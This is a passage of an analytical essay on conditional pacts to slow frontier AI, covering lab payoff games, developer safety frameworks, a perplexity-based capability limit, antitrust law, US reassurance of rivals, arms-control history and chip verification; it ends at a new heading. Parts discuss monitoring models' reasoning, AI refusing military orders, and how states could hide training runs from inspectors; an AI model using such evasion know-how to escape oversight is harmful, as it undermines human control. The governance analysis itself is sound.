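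The laboratory and its rival would both rather pace together than race together. But the laboratory does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival paces, the laboratory gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the laboratory gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the laboratory promised to pace whatever happened, and kept its word, the rival would race and the laboratory would get 0.

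Now suppose the two can sign a pact that takes effect only when both have signed, so neither risks being bound alone. If the rival refuses, the laboratory still gets the 1 it would have had without signing. If the rival signs and both keep the pact, each gets 3.

Once the pact is in force, each laboratory can still get 4 by racing in secret. The condition protects a laboratory from being the only one to sign, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to comply. If one point is worth 2 billion dollars, the gain from racing in secret is the same G as before, and deterring it takes the same penalty. Until something deters it, joining is risky for an honest laboratory, which gets 0 if it keeps the pact and its rival breaks it. Staying out is worth 1, so an honest laboratory should sign only if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of complying.

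The payoffs might be different for managers who fear the next model. If racing alone is worth only 2 to them, because a dangerous model would harm them too, then pacing is their best reply to a rival that paces. A pact between two laboratories run by such managers needs no penalty, provided each is confident that the other will pace. A developer who says it would slow down if others did is in effect claiming to have these payoffs. The mimicry problem applies here, because a developer whose payoff from racing alone is 4 would make the same claim.

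### How many must sign, and how soon cheating must come to light

In the table, each laboratory starts with 1, loses 1 if it paces, and gains 3 if the other one paces. The game can be extended to five laboratories by letting each gain 0.75 for every other laboratory that paces, which still adds up to 3 if all four do.

| Laboratories in the pact | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
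| None | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

If two of the five laboratories paced while the other three raced, the two would be worse off than with no pact, so the pact should not take effect until at least three have signed. But a threshold of three also tends to produce exactly three signatories, because a fourth laboratory would get a payoff of 2.25 by joining and 3.25 by staying out. A threshold of five would do better, because each laboratory would know that refusing would cut its payoff from 3 to 1. However, any one of them could then block the pact or demand something in return for signing.

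The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only if it was ratified by rich countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Many observers thought Russia had ratified in exchange for that support.

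The Kyoto Protocol's threshold for taking effect counted emissions as well as countries. An AI pact would need something similar, because five signatures would mean little if the signatories owned few chips. A pact might take effect once laboratories with 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. It could then take effect without small companies, but not without any company that had more than 20% of that computing power.

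The signatories also need to find out about cheating quickly. Treat the payoffs in the two-laboratory table as monthly, and suppose that an honest laboratory goes back to racing as soon as it discovers that its rival has cheated. A cheat then gets 4 a month for the m months before anyone notices, and 1 a month afterwards. With δ as the discount factor for one month, keeping the pact is more profitable when

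3 / (1 − δ) > (4 × (1 − δᵐ) + δᵐ) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵐ > 1/3.

If there is a 10% chance each month that the race will end, so that δ is 0.9, the pact holds as long as cheating is discovered within ten months. If the chance is 20%, the limit is four months, and if it is 50%, one month. OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training in October 2026, which would be quick enough in all three cases. A run in a secret data centre might stay hidden for much longer. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the honest laboratory can catch up once it starts racing again. If a few months' head start decides the race, the threat to resume will not deter cheating.

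### A model in which developers copy the most successful

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a similar game in a population of 100 developers, which meet in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those that do best. Each pair races for a large prize that takes about 100 steps of development to reach. At each step a developer can pay for safety precautions or skip them, which makes development s times as fast. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

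If unsafe developers work twice as fast as safe ones, two of them will share the prize in half the time. As a group, they do better than safe developers if the risk of disaster is below 50% (in general, 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times faster unsafe developers work). Unsafe behaviour still spreads above 50%, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. It stops spreading only when the risk is above about 83%, or 1 − 1/(3s). Between 50% and 83%, developers take risks that leave them all worse off than if they had all worked safely.

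In the model, punishing all unsafe behaviour also suppresses risks that are worth taking, and a regulator seldom knows in advance how risky a technology is. Han and colleagues therefore let each developer offer to commit to safety before the race, and the commitment stands only if both agree. A developer who breaks it is slowed down, either by the other developer, who also loses some speed, or by an outside institution, without slowing the honest developer. Developers who never committed can take risks without punishment. The possible strategies include behaving safely only under a commitment, and committing and then cheating.

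Commitments backed by sanctions made development much safer in the dangerous middle range than punishment alone did, without discouraging worthwhile risks. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments work only if the other developer or an institution enforces them. This agrees with the simple game, in which laboratories sign because the promise is conditional but comply only if breaking it carries a penalty.

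The model is a poor guide to how much risk developers should be free to take because it counts their earnings but not harm to the public. A 49% chance of disaster can therefore count as worth taking. If a failure could hurt millions of people, most of the range that the model leaves unregulated would need regulation too. The model also assumes that sanctions soon follow cheating, which makes enforcement look easier than it would be for a hidden training run.

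### What developers have said they would do

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would decide whether its rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. It does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. The promise would also be hardest to keep when it applied, because investors would have spent the most and the rival would be about to win. Still, a leading project that believed the promise would have less reason to cut corners, because it would expect OpenAI to help.

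Other clauses let a developer do less if a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some protections only if others in the field adopted similar ones.

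Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model have a sound rationale, because once one such model is available, withholding a second protects few people. But they tie a developer's conduct to that of its least careful rival. Suppose each of four rivals has an independent 10% chance of releasing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 34%, and a single release could excuse every other developer. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. An outside assessor could make that decision instead.

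Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause alone and now separates what it will do by itself from what it will do only with others. It admitted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, but the next step in Amodei's September plan requires companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. A further step would bring in other governments, with inspections. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the companies might agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before being developed further. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to build more AI.

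*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of Amodei's plan within hours. If all four would prefer to pace development together, they are closer to agreement than the prisoner's dilemma implies. But none of them named the terms that would oblige his company to slow down, so each can still reject any actual offer as inadequate.

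Two months earlier, in late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the development of automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces it in full. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By one count made on 28 July, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

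The letter sets no condition for acting, because its signatories promised nothing. They asked for the option to slow down and left governments and the industry to decide whether to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, accused them of "softpedaling" because they wrote only that society "may need" to buy time. Thezvi replies that the cautious wording allowed people who think a slowdown would be premature to sign. The request was well chosen, because laboratories can't keep a pact for long without tools to check on each other, and those tools take time to build.

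### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's published figures, which use a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more powerful abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68.

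OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI development but set no first limit and no starting date, according to Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). As an example of a milestone that would let developers go further, he gave a successor to the monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning. Reuters found no account of how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

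Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, this would mainly mean showing that they could still monitor their models. Society would decide how much smarter than people AI should become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

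A shared number would make a breach easier to recognise, but this one has serious defects. Companies divide text into pieces differently, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more pieces per word. This makes each piece easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this would not be hard. The companies would still have to agree on a formula, and each would prefer the one that gave it more room.

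Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, although later stages of training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go much below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a company could probably worsen its score on purpose with little harm to the abilities it cares about. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

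OpenAI gave something up by publishing them, because competitors now know more about its position. That makes the proposal more than cheap talk, though the limits would require a much larger sacrifice.

### Two ways to organise a slowdown

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all then study the danger, take precautions, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

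Karnofsky described pressure on staff at Anthropic to deny that a model is dangerous. The scheme reduces this pressure because a company that admits to a danger stops its rivals as well as itself, and so does not lose ground to them. But a company that is falling behind could gain by reporting a danger that would halt the leader, so someone other than the reporting company needs to confirm the result.

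GovAI's researchers considered four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure enforces it. In the next, developers sign an agreement, like the pact between the two laboratories. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires testing and pausing.

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* about a week after the employees' letter. All four options in the paper are rules that the US government would impose, so no company would have to wait for its competitors to sign.

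| Option | Example of a rule | What outside auditors would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power in use serves outside customers | Whether any of it is doing something else |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results | How the company divides its chips, and whether it publishes |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a task counts as AI research |
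| Risk ceiling | Less than a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe | How dangerous the company's work is |

The project prefers the risk ceiling if governments could run it well, because it would slow companies down only when doing so reduced the danger. It would also be the easiest option to dispute. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the ceiling against a firm it disliked. The project concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk by aviation standards.

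Fixed shares of computing power are cruder, but they suit a pact between rivals better because an auditor can count chips far sooner than experts can agree on a danger. Publishing the safety research deals with one obvious way of cheating, since a company that secretly improved its products under the name of safety research would have to share the results with its competitors. GovAI's scheme, by contrast, would let everyone train at full speed until a model failed a test, so it would depend on the test being good.

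Only the risk ceiling depends explicitly on what a rival does. The project suggests lowering it if China adopted similar rules and raising it if China sped up. Even so, its researchers don't think the United States must wait for China. If American companies slowed, Chinese ones would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements among competitors simply to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into that category, in which case courts would be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. The risk would be much smaller if companies jointly paid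 for safety research and each set its own pace.

In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from a professional society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price on the ground that cheap engineering was dangerous. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) draws a comparison with European carmakers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, while an AI pact would aim to make models safer, but in both cases competitors agree to hold back a technology.

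Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the reactions, which were cool. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that post under President Biden, argued that companies can already legally work together on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

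Officials are right that much cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and warnings about dangerous model behaviour look similar. But that policy doesn't cover agreements on when to train or release a model, which companies would need in order to pace AI development together. New guidance would help only partly, because private parties could still sue for three times their losses.

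Even a public conditional promise might cause antitrust trouble. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which he would end a price war with the company's only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. A promise to delay a training run if other developers do is not about prices, but a cautious lawyer would probably keep it vague, which would make it less credible.

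The safest solution is for a government to impose the limit or supervise the agreement, as Amodei suggested when he asked for mediation or waivers. Antitrust law could be a real reason for delay or a convenient excuse. To tell which, outsiders can check whether a company has submitted a specific draft to the Justice Department, which will review proposed conduct and state whether it intends to sue.

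### A condition that is never met

A conditional promise costs nothing if its condition is never met. Suppose a laboratory would lose 2 billion dollars by waiting and thinks there is a 2% chance that its rivals will accept its terms. The promise then costs it 40 million dollars on average, even if it intends to comply. If every developer in the world must agree, the chance is close to zero, so the promise costs the laboratory almost nothing and is cheap talk.

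The charge fits the current statements fairly well. OpenAI said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. Nobody can yet say what event would call for giving up superintelligence. As of 23 November, Infobae had found no signed agreement on Pachocki's limits and no public reply from another laboratory.

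But a condition can go unmet through no fault of the company that made the promise, so companies should be judged on whether they make it more likely to be met. Their record on that is better. Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's published figures both supply some of the information a pact would need. OpenAI could go further by naming a first limit, and Anthropic by stating which companies would have to join before it slowed down again.

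The invented laboratory could make its promise costly by making only part of it conditional. It might wait one month whatever happens, plus one more month for each of its three main rivals that commits to the same terms by a fixed date. If a regulator approved the arrangement, a trustee could hold the signed commitments and publish them all together, so that nobody had to go first. Each month of delay costs this laboratory half a billion dollars, so it would lose that much even if no rival joined.

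## Promises between rival states

A trustee can hold several laboratories' signed commitments because a court would punish the trustee for cheating them. No court has that power over governments. The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states, but only the UN Security Council can enforce its judgments, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

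A state therefore keeps a promise to a rival because it wants to anyway, or because the rival would notice a breach and retaliate. The rival might abandon its own side of the bargain, impose sanctions or go to war. In the test p × L > G, both p and L depend on the rival.

### A penalty that stops working

Suppose a state promises not to use its AI systems against a rival. The rival is certain to notice a breach and can then inflict a loss of 10 units. Breaking the promise today would gain the state 4 units, so it keeps its word. Some years later it has a decisive lead in AI, and breaking the promise would gain it 50. A penalty of 10 would no longer deter it, and the penalty has probably shrunk, because a state that far ahead could block some of the retaliation. If it could block 70%, the loss would be only 3.

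The rival can foresee this while it is still strong enough to act, so it may attack or sabotage the leading state before the balance of power changes. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future position, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise.

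### The case for demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest apply this problem to the United States, which they think might obtain AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before other countries do. Some analysts expect this to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on every front indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether this is possible, since the United States would also have to make itself nearly safe from nuclear retaliation. But an adversary might start a war merely because it feared "trampling", their term for the United States using its advantage to threaten the adversary's survival.

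Patell and Guest propose that the United States persuade its adversaries that it would not trample them even if it easily could. They claim only that this strategy, which they call restraint, deserves comparison with alternatives such as preserving a balance of AI power between countries or not building such powerful AI systems. Restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making a ruinous war less likely. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

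The strategy concerns the government, although companies build the models, because the government can buy what the companies make and adversaries may see little difference between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

### Why spending money does not reassure

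In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its adversary cannot tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to trample the adversary. Suppose, for illustration, that an early war would leave each side 20 worse off, and that trampling would leave an aggressive United States 50 better off and the adversary 100 worse off. A restrained United States would gain nothing by trampling.

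A restrained United States would pay up to 20 in sunk costs to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would both avoid the war and gain 50 later. The adversary learns nothing from a payment, because an aggressive government would make any payment that a restrained one would. Installment costs have the same problem. Gorbachev's tank withdrawals were more convincing because an aggressor would have needed the tanks.

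A penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise believable, but in the model the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from trampling, which is 50. Even an aggressive government would then keep its promise, so the adversary would not need to know which kind of government it faced. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be so large a penalty, because a state that dominates all the others has little need of their goodwill. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully.

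Changes of government make the promise harder to believe. The adversary in the model will hold off only if the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which is 20% here. If that chance were 6% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 20% in the fourth year. This limit matters only while the penalty is below 50, because a larger penalty would deter an aggressive successor too.

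### State escrow

Reducible costs look stronger because they don't depend on voters or allies wanting to punish a broken promise. The United States could hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it trampled an adversary. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with this approach.

One question is when the host should return the assets. If the United States got them back on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and then attack. It might instead keep many AI chips indefinitely in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Or the host could return the assets a set time after the United States reached some milestone in AI, which would give adversaries time to catch up or negotiate.

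The second difficulty is the size of the deposit. An amount large enough to matter may be politically impossible to deposit, and economic growth could later make it trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are a poor store of value because newer ones overtake them within a few years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them and could stop doing so.

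Finally, a dominant United States might take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack on the adversary, so that the United States would have to strike the host and the adversary at once. Destroying the assets also removes the host's temptation to falsely declare a breach in order to keep them.

### Guarantees that remove the option

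A state could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or designing weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for trampling, even when their operator orders it.

Nobody can yet make AI systems reliably refuse military work. Even a system that did refuse might, through ordinary science, invent something the military could use without its help. It might also help to build a successor with no such guarantee. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but making that refusal permanent would make it harder to correct a system with the wrong goals. South Africa could melt down the cores of its bombs, but there is no equivalent way to remove a general ability to do research.

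Another version would restrict the weapons. An "active shield" would be locked so that it could fire only in response to an attack. Adversaries would have to believe that the lock worked, that the United States was not secretly building unlocked replacements, and that locked weapons made up most of its arsenal. The sensors that detect an attack would have to be impossible for either side to fool, yet in negotiations each government would have a reason to push for triggers that it privately knew how to fake. A simpler lock might stop a missile from working inside the adversary's borders, because the missile would only need to detect its own location.

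The last idea is automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the United States would automatically damage its own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Snapback, a mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is a partial precedent. Any participant could complain to the Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions on Iran would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But snapback restored a penalty that other countries imposed on Iran. No state has agreed to a system that would disable part of its own military, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

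Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these mechanisms today, and they don't think it's clear that it should. Escrow and guarantees look stronger than other devices mainly because the arguments against relying on sunk costs and reputation don't apply to them. No government has tried them on anything like this scale.

### Measures available now

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures.

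| Measure | How it could reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives adversaries fresh evidence of American aims, and shows Washington whether they believe it | Talk is cheap, and reveals little about conduct after a decisive lead |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave | Makes models less willing to help with trampling | Training doesn't always make a model follow its specification |
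| Hardware that prevents models from having certain abilities | Could rule out the most threatening ones | May take several years to develop |
| Leaders with a record of restraint | Makes present aims more believable | Leaders change, and so do their views |
| Strict rules for the government's own use of AI | Adds monitoring and delay before anyone can use an unrestricted model | The delays would be minor |
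| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | Stops the Pentagon from limiting what it tells Congress about AI weapons | May reveal that such weapons are coming |
| A larger role for Congress before a first strike | Raises the political price for a president who acts alone | Present definitions may not cover an attack by AI |

The effect of a law on war powers would depend heavily on its wording. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A first strike by AI weapons could fall outside this definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president can also limit advance notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, and can sometimes give none until afterwards. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for telling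 Congress.

None of these measures comes close to a penalty of 50, but they could still be enough if the adversary is unsure that it faces a threat at all. In the numerical example, the adversary attacks only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would gain it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 21% chance of being trampled, so the adversary attacks. If diplomacy and better oversight lowered the 60% to 50%, the chance of being trampled would fall to 17.5% and the adversary would wait. If the adversary were certain of the first two, the same measures would leave that chance at 50%, and it would still attack.

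The reassurance may also be needed only until the adversary catches up. Modest measures therefore suit the present, while nobody knows whether AI can bring a decisive advantage. They would work least well if one country were clearly about to gain such an advantage.

### What weakened earlier agreements

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they signed nothing that bound them to the pause. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce it first. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would test again, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which must have taken long preparation. The United States was not ready to respond on that scale. If a pause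 in AI training rested on two leaders' public statements, one side could likewise assemble its data, chips and staff during the pause and start training the day after withdrawing. To prevent this, a written agreement would need a notice period and limits on preparation.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bound its members never to develop or stockpile germ weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Because there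 was almost no chance of detection, even a severe penalty would have deterred little. The treaty may also have made cheating more valuable, because the United States had given up its own germ weapons. A ban on secret AI projects would have both weaknesses if nobody could look for the projects.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The text required the signatories to consult if a dispute arose, and to go to the Security Council if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized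 Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Western governments imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but the memorandum did not require them to. Ukraine had given up something it could not get back in return for promises that Russia could break at any time. A country that gave up its AI chips in return for a rival's assurances would take the same risk. It would be safer to hand them over in stages, as the rival took steps that were just as hard to reverse.

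The 2015 Iran deal had the verification that the germ weapons treaty lacked. Iran cut the number of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by about two-thirds and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions. He could do this by himself because President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. About a year after the American withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspections showed who had broken the deal, but its "snapback" clause, which could restore UN sanctions, could punish only Iran. The United States faced no penalty that could keep a new president in the deal.

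New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads from 2018 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. The following year it suspended its participation, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The fixed end date helped make the treaty acceptable, but it meant that the two governments had to agree on a successor while they were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. An AI agreement could instead renew automatically every year unless one side gave several years' notice, so that a bad year in relations would not end it.

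### A test ban that held

Two years after the testing moratorium collapsed, the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three has carried out such a test since, although both superpowers kept developing new warheads for decades.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required little that its members were unwilling to give. They could still test underground, so a secret test in the air would have gained them little. The treaty left out underground tests because negotiators had failed to agree on how many inspections were needed to police them. Each side could detect most tests above ground by itself, from fallout and later from satellites. A country could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States also stayed ready to resume atmospheric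 testing in case the Soviet Union did so by surprise, as it had in 1961.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had failures. Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, and both sides complained. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The ban also did little to slow the arms race. An AI agreement modeled on the treaty would ban something that rivals can detect and do without, but large training runs are hard to detect and hard to give up.

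### What rivals can check in AI development

Satellites can photograph data centres, which are large and use enormous amounts of power, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check three things: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model that a country submits for testing is the one it actually uses. The paper assumes that cheats would have the resources of a major government.

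| What a rival wants to know | Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Possible now, if the country lets them in |
| Where the chips are | Each chip proves its location by how fast it answers distant servers | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Whether a large run is under way | The data centre accounts for its chips' time, and inspectors repeat some of the work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
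| Whether a large run is under way | Slow connections between small groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, plus access to it |
| Whether a large run is under way | A secure processor attached to each chip checks its work | One design might take under two years to build and test |
| Whether the tested model is the real one | Protected areas on the chip run only code that both sides have approved | Early versions exist but might not withstand a state |
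| Any of these | Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their supply chain, because searching for hidden data centres is less reliable and several smaller ones may be able to train one model together. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would record where each chip started and then verify that it stayed at its declared location.

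Inspectors would next have to account for how the chips spent their time. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm that 65 million went on serving customers. The other 7 million are unexplained, too few for a forbidden run that needs 50 million. But over eight months the unexplained hours would add up to 56 million, and eight such data centres together would reach that total in one month. An agreement would therefore need to limit each country's total unexplained chip-hours over the whole period.

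Slower connections between groups of chips are attractive because inspectors would not need to read anyone's code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips answering users need to send out little more than text. If each group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data with other groups only slowly, the data centre could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training large models.

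Some of these checks have moved closer to use since 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built software to estimate which country a chip is in. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it might help an honest owner find stolen chips but would not satisfy a rival government. Patell and Guest cite an estimate of "several years" for developing secure processors of the kind in the table, longer than Scher and Thiergart estimated for one design.

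American export controls can both help and hinder verification. Scher and Thiergart expected them to help by concentrating the chips in fewer countries. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own supply. Inspectors could not track Chinese-made chips from production onward unless China let them into its factories.

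A limit on the size of training runs or on perplexity does not capture what later stages of training add. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover those stages and the everyday use of models. Human sources can help verify any kind of promise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, gave the first detailed inside account of the Soviet germ weapons programme.

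Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, if they had the political will to admit inspectors. Most of the methods that would make inspections less intrusive still need years of research. A government that doesn't fund that research until it wants an agreement may have to choose between intrusive inspections and trusting the other state without verification.

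### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

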